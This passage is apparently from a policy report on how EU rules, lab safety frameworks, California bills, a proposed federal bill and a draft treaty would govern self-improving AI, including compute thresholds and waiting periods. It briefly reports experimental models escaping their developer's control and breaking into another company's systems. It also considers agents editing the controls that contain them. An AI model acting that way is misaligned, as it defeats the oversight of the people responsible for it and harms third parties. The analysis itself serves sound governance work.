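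Regulators would also have to decide how precise a plan must be, because the vaguer it is, the closer approving it comes to approving every future version of the system. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the definition needs.

Change plans would probably suit narrow AI products first. The purpose and acceptance rate of Cursor's Tab are nearly as easy to state as Fibresolve's purpose and error rate. A coding agent that can run any command on a computer is much harder to describe. Its developer could still write a plan that kept the agent's tools and permissions the same and capped several dangerous skills. But the reviewer would have less reason than the FDA does to believe that the plan covered everything important.

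## The European Union: substantial modification and the one-third test

The European Union's AI Act has separate tests for changes to AI products and changes to general-purpose models. The test for products is whether a change affects the product's purpose or its compliance with the law, while the test for models is mostly how much computation the change took. Both tests can apply to an AI agent, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers an agent to be an AI system that typically contains a general-purpose model.

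### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The product test applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Under Article 43(4), the provider must then carry out a new conformity assessment.

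Planned changes to systems that keep learning do not count as substantial modifications. *Article 43* of the AI Act requires the provider to have determined these changes by the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed them. This resembles the American plan for device changes, but often no outside body reviews the planned changes, because providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI built into a regulated product follows that product's usual procedure.

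A company can make a substantial modification without changing the model's weights, because the definition covers a change to any part of the system. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and later lets it keep notes on which applicants managers preferred. If the company had not planned for this and the notes lead the agent to discriminate, the company would probably need a new assessment. It might not need one for new weights that only make the rankings more accurate, because a gain in capability doesn't count unless it affects the system's compliance or purpose.

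Few of the self-improving systems that researchers have built would come under this test. The Darwin Gödel Machine was used only in a laboratory. Coding assistants such as Claude Code are on the market, but writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

The test also doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time.

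artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which marks the amendments, shows no change to the definition of substantial modification. The amendments did change Article 43, but the Commission's online copy doesn't include them yet, so its paragraph 4 is still the 2024 wording.

### One third of the original training

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

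Many companies modify a model that somebody else made, and the Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". It uses computation as the indicator. If *C* is the training computation of the original model and *M* is the computation used to modify it, the company becomes a provider when

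$$M > \frac{C}{3}$$

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company fine-tunes that model on data the model generated itself, using 10²² FLOP. This is over a hundred times what SEAL's two rounds of training used, but only about 0.03% of the original computation and a thousandth of the threshold. A new scaffold or a year of accumulated memory uses no training computation, so neither would make the company a provider, no matter how much it improved the system's capabilities.

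Developers often keep their training computation secret. If a company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces *C* with a legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The results for three models, the first without systemic risk, would be:

| Training computation of the original | Line if the company knows it | Line if the company can't know or estimate it |
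|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The fallback is much stricter for the largest models. In the last row, it lowers the threshold by a factor of 50, but the fine-tune at 10²² FLOP would still fall short by a factor of more than 300.

The guidelines don't explain how to count a series of small modifications. In the earlier illustration of live training on 10,000 chips, each five-hour update took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the Commission added the updates together, a company updating someone else's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model at that rate would exceed the one-third threshold after 56 updates, in less than 12 days. If the Commission judged each update separately, the company would never exceed it.

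A company that becomes a provider this way has to document its modification and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission expects this to happen "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*.

The European Commission can amend or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology changes. In May 2026, the page for the guidelines still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date.

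### Computation spent on generating data

When a model is trained on its own output, generating the examples may take more computation than training on them. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission counts both. If the examples are not public, the company must include the computation used to generate all of them, even those it later discarded.

Counting the computation used to generate training data raises the total for the 10²² FLOP fine-tune. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating takes about two. If the company kept one in ten generated tokens, generating the data would take another 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The total would then be 0.14% of the original computation, still far below a third.

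Companies can leave out of the total any computation used for safety tests, training a separate reward model, or research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". The research exemption may become hard to apply. When Claude tests new training methods, as it did in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, an AI learns many of the lessons. On a literal reading, the computation for such experiments would count towards the total if the results improved the model, but the guidelines don't discuss this case.

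### Why the Commission chose computation

The Commission concedes that training computation is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but uses it for mainly practical reasons. Officials could not write a precise list of everything a general-purpose model must be able to do, and even small companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them. Computation combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that businesses should not be "unduly burdened" for making a small modification.

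The Commission made the test relative so that it would treat large and small models equally. Training a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*PD* operations. If a company then trains the same model on *D′* new tokens, the ratio is

$$\frac{6PD'}{6PD} = \frac{D'}{D}$$

Model size cancels out of the one-third test, so a company exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, the threshold is 6 trillion. The test fits the duties on copyright and training data, since a company that adds that much data has a lot to disclose.

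The one-third test is a much poorer guide to changes in capability. OpenAI probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's training computation to turn it into o1, which was far better at science questions. An outside company that achieved the same improvement would have stayed well below the one-third threshold. The test also misses every gain from tools, scaffolds and longer computation.

The Commission relies partly on the original provider remaining responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold. It argues that the provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the model's systemic risk, which implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. That seems optimistic, because later users can try far more scaffolds and fine-tunes than a provider could test before release.

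The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines call for a judgement in each case. The Commission therefore has some room to treat a small but powerful fine-tune as significant, although its FAQ presents the figure more like a fixed limit.

Other critics worry that computation thresholds cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They suggest that the Commission raise the threshold or also consider capabilities. Raising the threshold would also raise the fallback threshold for companies that modify a model with systemic risk, so even fewer would become providers.

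The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, has explored measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Testers could compare the capabilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to individual questions. This could identify a fine-tune that uses little compute but has a large effect, which the one-third test misses. But the company would need tests that covered the right abilities, and would have to run them after every change that might matter.

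### Later training by the original provider

The one-third test doesn't apply to the company that made the model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the original provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. If o1 was GPT-4o after further training, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the EU would treat the two as one model. Under this rule, a provider could train a model on the model's own output for years without creating a new model.

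However, the provider's computation is cumulative. If its model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has to monitor the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. A model that started at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the threshold after 200 rounds of fine-tuning at 10²² FLOP each.

Once a model poses systemic risk, its provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. It can show this by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Providers that sign up must write a Model Report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

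### When a Model Report needs updating

A provider must update its report if it has reason to believe that the case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One example in the European Commission's text is a material change in what the model can do, whether from more training or from "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems.

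These examples cover much more than the one-third test. New tools and longer computation can require an update even when the model gets no further training. Scaffolding isn't on the list, but a new scaffold is a change in how a system incorporates the model. Providers also have to test their models with scaffolds and tools similar to those they expect people to use.

Memory isn't on the list either. A set of notes that made a model much better at cyberattacks would probably require an update because it would undermine the earlier risk assessment, but a note about a user's time zone would not require one. Most changes fall between these, and the word "materially" leaves the provider to decide which of them matter.

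A change in internal use can also require an update, because the code defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors". For example, if a company has been using a model to write code and now lets it design and run training experiments for the next model, the use has changed materially even if the weights and tools are the same. The report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

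The chapter lists the ability to self-improve as a possible source of systemic risk. It also names self-improvement as a possible cause of "loss of control", one of four risks that every provider following the chapter must assess.

Small changes are harder to catch because each may be too minor to require an update. The code therefore requires providers to run lighter tests at set points, which they might define by time, training computation or access to tools. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies.

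One exception covers a model that is about as safe as a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. A company therefore can't release a long series of versions and compare each only with the one before. This resembles a limit on the total change since the last approved version, but a product that changes every five hours would change nearly 900 times in six months.

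### Assessment without prior approval

These rules require companies to assess risks, keep records and inform regulators, but none requires a human to approve an AI system's self-improvement before it happens. A substantial modification leads to a new conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself. A company that makes a modification above the one-third threshold takes on a provider's legal duties.

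The Code of Practice comes closest to an approval rule. A provider may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Senior managers are responsible for those risks, so a person would normally sign off on the assessment. But that person works for the provider and approves a judgement about the whole model, not each improvement. The AI Office receives the report, but its approval is not required. If the office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

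The timing is also looser for changes that a company uses only internally. Before releasing a deliberate change that requires an update, the company must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report. For an internal change, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning that the old justification may no longer hold. An agent working inside the company could rewrite itself many times before the company updates the report, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in two weeks.

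A new model that the company never releases may not have a Model Report, because the first one is due when the model goes on the market. But the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether that covers a model used only for AI research.

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models, and require providers to reduce a model's risks or recall it. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether one third is the right threshold.

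## Frontier developers: company policies, California law and new bills

Before the EU wrote its code, the leading AI companies had their own rules about when to retest a model. Their safety policies list capabilities, such as giving serious help with making a biological weapon, that would require stronger safeguards. Each policy also has to specify how much a model can change before its last test results stop being useful. The companies revise these policies often, so the version dates matter.

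### Anthropic's fourfold rule and its replacement

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set two limits on how far its models could change between full rounds of testing. One was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better training methods. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation, where elicitation means getting more out of a finished model with better prompts, tools and scaffolds. If *E* stands for effective compute and *t* for the time since the last full round, Anthropic had to test again when

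$$\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{tested}}} \geq 4 \quad \text{or} \quad t \geq 6 \text{ months}$$

The comparison was with the last fully tested model, not the previous version, so fifteen successive gains of 10% would have reached the first limit (1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2) even if nobody had thought any one of them worth testing. Effective compute also accounts for efficiency gains better than a plain FLOP threshold. If an AI finds a training method that needs half as many operations, the FLOP total falls while effective compute stays the same.

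The six-month limit was cruder. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much prompts, tools and scaffolds improved its models. The limit could have let a scaffold as effective as Google's Naptime go nearly six months without new tests, and it would have required a full round of tests after six months of trivial changes. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the interval at three months, but the company found that this led staff to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing.

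Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped both limits. Anthropic now writes a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it has to discuss how that model changes the assessment. The policy sets no number for "significantly", so the fixed part of the rule is the reporting interval, which allows more change when progress speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, six months now brings about as much progress as a year used to.

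### What makes OpenAI and Google DeepMind test again

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering what a whole system can do. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. The framework lists new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, along with three other cases.

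The first is an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, including a significant agent that only OpenAI's staff use. A scaffold like the Darwin Gödel Machine's could therefore lead to an old model being tested again, even if its weights hadn't changed. But the Darwin Gödel Machine itself probably wouldn't have qualified, because it did no better than an agent that people had already built around the same model.

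A change in deployment conditions can also require new tests. OpenAI's examples include letting users fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant features, if existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer apply as a result. Launching a memory feature could count. But nothing in the framework suggests that each note the model later saves would count, even a note containing a program as useful as GPT-4o's puzzle solver.

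For incremental updates, the condition is an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI can't know about such an increase without measuring it, so it runs quick automated tests first and keeps slower, expert-led studies for models that do well on them. This is sensible, but it works only if the automated tests cover the ability that improved.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, used numbers much like Anthropic's. It aimed to run "early warning" tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions kept the tests but dropped those figures. Each test has an alert threshold, set low enough to leave a margin for improvements before the next round, and the company can test more often or lower the threshold if progress speeds up. Its testers also try to give the model the kind of scaffold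 that people are likely to use, so the margin only has to cover scaffolds better than theirs. Davidson and colleagues found that nobody knows how large that margin should be.

All three policies treat AI research itself as a capability to watch, and their thresholds for it are based on results. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement is fully automated AI research, or a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has a level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and it extends formal safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its most advanced research levels. Both thresholds apply whether the acceleration came from new weights or a better scaffold.

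The weakness of a capability threshold is that someone has to decide when a model has crossed it. METR, which had far better access than most outsiders get, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. At all three companies, the developer's own staff make this judgement.

### What SB 53 counts, and what it leaves undefined

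California turned part of this into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Under the definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, small updates add up. A model's total compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. At the rate in the earlier illustration of live training, a model that started at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would become a frontier model in less than 12 days. The European guidelines leave open whether successive updates are added together when a company modifies someone else's model.

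The list does not mention computation spent on generating training data, which the European Commission counts for the largest models. Nor does it mention scaffolds, prompts or memory. The law measures computing power used to train the model, and writing a scaffold uses none, so a new scaffold would add nothing to the total even if it were a "material modification". Even if the computation spent searching for a scaffold counted, it would be tiny compared with 10²⁶ FLOP.

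Once a model is over the threshold, the law's main trigger is the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at release, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. No official has to approve the release. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes this as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

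SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified version". Two companies could therefore make the same change, reach different conclusions about whether it needs a new report, and both comply with the law as long as each followed its own framework.

OpenAI's practice just before the law took effect suggests how a company might read the phrase. In September 2025, when it released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for programming, it published an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation. The addendum covered a named model with new weights. If only such models need reports, Anthropic's changes to Claude Code's system prompt and default effort setting in spring 2026 would not have needed them, because the models stayed the same.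 A company could read the phrase more broadly and count a new tool or a large increase in inference compute, as the EU's Code of Practice does, but SB 53 gives it little reason to publish extra reports.

Internal use mostly doesn't trigger the transparency report, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A model that only rewrites code inside the company therefore needs no report. The larger developers must still describe how they manage risks from internal use, and they must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months.

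Self-improvement alone is not a catastrophic risk under the law. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An AI that doubled the speed of its developer's research would not meet the definition unless that work led to such an incident.

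### AB 1: assessment before internal use

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced several bills that would go further. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. According to *RTFB*, a guide to the bills by an AI policy writer (Mowshowitz, 2026), the act would lower the computation threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and classify recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

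The lower threshold would cover more companies. The heaviest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 53 bases its stricter duties on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with almost no customers can avoid them. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's rules to model development.

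The most important change for an approval rule is that developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. An AI can speed up research for months before customers see it, and under SB 53 the company doesn't have to publish its detailed report until release.

A new scaffold, prompt or set of notes would probably not trigger another assessment by itself, because the duty applies to a frontier model. But judging whether a model will contribute to recursive self-improvement requires considering the tools and scaffold it will work with, so a serious assessment would have to test the model as an agent. If engineers later built a much better scaffold, the assessment could be out of date even though the model had passed.

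Assessment requirements are also hard to apply to models that change continuously. Developers use many intermediate versions of a model during training, and a system like SEAL produces a new set of weights every time it learns a passage. Developers would need thousands of assessments if each version counted as a model, but if only the finished model counted, they could do a good deal of research with unfinished versions before any assessment.

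AB 1's definition of recursive self-improvement will decide some of these cases, but Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't include it. The term is commonly used for AI systems that build more capable successors, and Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses it that way when describing the companion bill, SB 27. The Darwin Gödel Machine would meet that description if a new version of an agent counts as a successor, but not if a successor has to be a new model. It is doubtful that AlphaEvolve's faster kernel would meet it under either reading, since the kernel was one small contribution to a successor that people built.

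The bill could also help catch scaffold changes without defining them, because the state would assign independent evaluators to work inside the large developers. An on-site evaluator could notice that a company's research agent had become much better, whichever part of it had changed, though noticing a change is a weaker check than approving it. The bill would also let the California Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, which it could use to contain a serious incident.

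In support of the bill, Bauer-Kahan argues that the public depends too much on what companies choose to disclose. In the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether SB 53 required a report to the government. Under that law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model that deceives its developer can count in some circumstances. AB 1 would cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

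### SB 27: limits on computation, use and growth

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the more aggressive of the two. Senator Josh Becker introduced it with the support of state Attorney General Rob Bonta and said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. Its main provisions limit how companies conduct AI research, regardless of what change the research produces.

The first is a cap on the share of computing power that a company devotes to AI research or, in Focal News' description, to recursive self-improvement. If a company uses computation *R* for the research and *T* for everything, the cap is a limit *c* on the ratio:

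$$\frac{R}{T} \leq c$$

The accounts of the bill give no figure for *c*, which the Office of Emergency Services would review every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could impose the limits only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options, so the cap may not start at any particular level.

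A proportional cap lets research grow with the company. Under a hypothetical 30% cap, a company with 100 units of computation may use 30 for research. If it doubles its computation to serve more customers, it may use 60, and the office would have to halve the cap to keep research at 30 units. Quarterly reviews make that possible, though the office would need the political support to keep lowering the cap.

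The cap would do little to limit changes to scaffolds, prompts or memory. The computation an agent uses to rewrite its own code would presumably count as research, but it is a tiny share of a large laboratory's total. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost only about $22,000, and SkillOpt's large gains came from a few edits to a text file. A company that had reached its cap might do more of this work, because it gives large gains for little computation.

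Data Governance Signal reports that companies would also have to issue monthly statements dividing their computation between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, and that independent evaluators would check the figures. Live training of the kind Cursor described doesn't fit easily into these categories, because the same computation answers a customer and produces data for the next update. AI research on safety can be just as hard to classify. Claude-powered agents did safety research when they looked for ways to supervise a stronger model, but some of the resulting methods could also make models more capable.

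SB 27's second limit is a delay before a company may use a new model in AI research. Focal News describes it as a wait before new models help train others internally. Only a new model would start the delay, so building a better scaffold around an old model presumably would not. A company could therefore improve its research agent much as the UK AI Security Institute improved its cyber scaffold, and use the result immediately.

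The bill's possible limits on capability growth could cover such changes. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing "potentially full speed limits" and even absolute caps on capabilities, with the government adjusting them over time. These limits would cover a scaffold if the state measured finished systems, but testing each model in the same simple scaffold would miss much of what companies gain from specialised ones.

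Measuring the speed would be hard in either case. METR made the best recent attempt, at Anthropic, and its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate. If the law had set a limit of twice the old rate, this estimate could not have shown whether Anthropic was breaking it. A limit on absolute capability in particular areas, such as cyberattacks, would be easier to test.

### Reasons for and against the California bills

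Becker argues for SB 27 on the grounds that competition keeps companies from slowing down by themselves. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker told a press conference "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside him, said companies know of basic safety practices but mostly don't follow them, because nobody has the time and no company wants to fall behind. If Adler is right, voluntary triggers for new tests will work least well when models are changing fastest.

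Mowshowitz supports both bills, though he expects AB 1 to need technical repairs. A year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, because he would have been too worried about the state implementing it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that waiting for Congress is no longer realistic. His argument depends heavily on that forecast, since someone who expects slower progress would have more reason to worry about an emergency office deciding every quarter how much research a company may do.

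Some employees of the affected companies support the bills. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both because he thinks waiting for a perfect bill would be a mistake, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes AB 1 and supports parts of SB 27, but worries about SB 27's fractional caps on computation.

Critics often object that rules on frontier AI are regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz replies that these bills meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This answers the objection fairly well for SB 27 if the bill really applies to five companies. But AB 1's lower threshold could reach smaller developers as training gets larger, although the strongest duties would still depend on spending.

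### Bills that would ban self-improvement

The two bills limit or examine self-improvement without forbidding it. Other lawmakers have proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI in the package introduced on December 7, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). That proposal is probably SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium.

The definition matters much more for a ban than for a requirement to assess risk. If it covers a harmless change, an assessment takes the company some time, but a ban makes the change illegal. If "self-improving AI" included any agent that saves useful notes, the moratorium would apply to ordinary uses of Claude Code. If it meant only AI that trains its successor with nobody involved, a company could avoid the moratorium by keeping one engineer in the process, as it could with the definition that Ginns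 and colleagues use.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans in September 2026 for a federal Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reported on the plans in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* on September 29, when no bill text was public and Khanna had shared only a summary, with CNBC. According to the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models from altering their "core objectives", or the controls that contain them or shut them down, without human involvement. Both bans would last until the federal government had safeguards in place and a new agency gave its approval.

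This is the closest of the American proposals to the Beijing red line, because it would require permission before the self-improvement happened. But the approval would come from a government agency and cover an activity, which sounds more like approving the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole loop than approving each of its eighty versions.

The second part of Khanna's ban would cover some scaffold changes that no computation threshold could. An agent's permissions and shutdown controls usually sit in the software around the model. If an agent edited the file that stops it from using the internet, the ban would seem to apply, even though the weights were the same and no benchmark score had risen. It is less clear whether a rewritten system prompt changes a model's "core objectives". A new prompt can switch an agent from maximising profit to minimising risk, but many people would call those tasks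 and use "objectives" only for what training has put into the weights.

Whether the bill covered ordinary improvements would depend on how it defined "recursively". A hyperagent that rewrites its own procedure for making improvements fits the term much better than a useful note that improves an agent once, although the hyperagent's gains levelled off in tests. If the bill covered only changes that a model makes without human involvement, it might also exclude changes that an AI drafts and an engineer merges, which is how most AI-written code now reaches production.

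Khanna said the proposal came from talks with safety organisations, including METR and MIRI, not from requests by AI executives. He argues that the technology carries "a civilizational extinction risk". The bill would also impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These penalties make a vague definition more dangerous, because an engineer would need to know beforehand whether a scaffold update was a crime.

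### Amodei's waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would make a frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

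Both waiting periods regulate the use of a model and leave people free to alter it. During the wait, engineers could fine-tune the new model, give it tools or rewrite its system prompt, as long as the model did not do capabilities research. The wait would not apply to a fine-tune if engineers wrote the training examples, but it would apply if the new model wrote them for its successor, as in SEAL, because the model would then be helping to build the next one. Meanwhile, the previous model could keep improving its own scaffold.

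This avoids much of the difficulty of defining an improvement, because a company can usually tell whether its researchers are using a particular model. But someone still has to decide when a model is "much stronger", and a developer that released a series of slightly stronger models might never have to wait unless each one was compared with the last model that had required a wait. Anthropic's 14-day trial is simpler in this respect because it applies to every new frontier model.

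The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by

$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

days of work at the new speed. Two invented values of *r* show the range:

| Wait | New model makes research 10% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
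| 14 days | 1.3 days lost | 7 days lost |
| 60 days | 5.5 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 8.2 days lost | 45 days lost |

The more a new model adds, therefore, the more companies lose by waiting. That is good for a rule meant to slow down recursive self-improvement, but it also means companies would have the strongest reason to seek exceptions in the cases that matter most.

A waiting period is useful only if somebody tests the model during it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The UK AI Security Institute spent about 14 days improving a single scaffold, so a 14-day wait would allow only a much narrower examination. The company may use the model when the wait ends, so a waiting period becomes an approval rule only if someone has the power to object, for example if regulators could extend the wait after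 a bad test result.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is harder to dismiss because Amodei heads a leading company, although the waiting period would mainly slow companies with the strongest models. Other critics doubt that short delays achieve much. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The main reason to put a waiting period into law is that competitors can continue when only one company delays.

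## A draft treaty: what outside inspectors could detect

An American law that slowed OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue, so MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting progress towards AI far more capable than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, each with a veto, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The team concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

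### Three limits on training

The draft sets limits at three amounts of training computation:

- Above **10²² FLOP**, a training run needs approval in advance.
- Above **10²³ FLOP**, further training of an existing model is banned.
- Above **10²⁴ FLOP**, all training is banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Models trained before the treaty could stay in use, whatever their size. In mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, many with openly released weights. Nobody could stop people from running the open-weight models, so the second limit is meant to prevent large changes to them. This limit is far stricter than the EU's one-third test. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU's threshold is 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,700 times the treaty's.

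To get approval, a developer would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could approve small changes to the procedure in advance, much as the FDA does with a change plan, and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires an outsider's consent before training starts.

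Fine-tuning counts as training, because the draft covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and self-play. SEAL's updates are therefore training runs, but two rounds of SEAL used less than a hundredth of the computation that would require approval. Live training could easily exceed the limits. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 chips, each five-hour update took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for the treaty to ban it. With 1,000 chips, both inspectors would have to sign off on each of the 1,752 updates a year. The definitions leave unclear whether computation is added up across successive runs on the same model.

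Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

### Finding the chips and watching them

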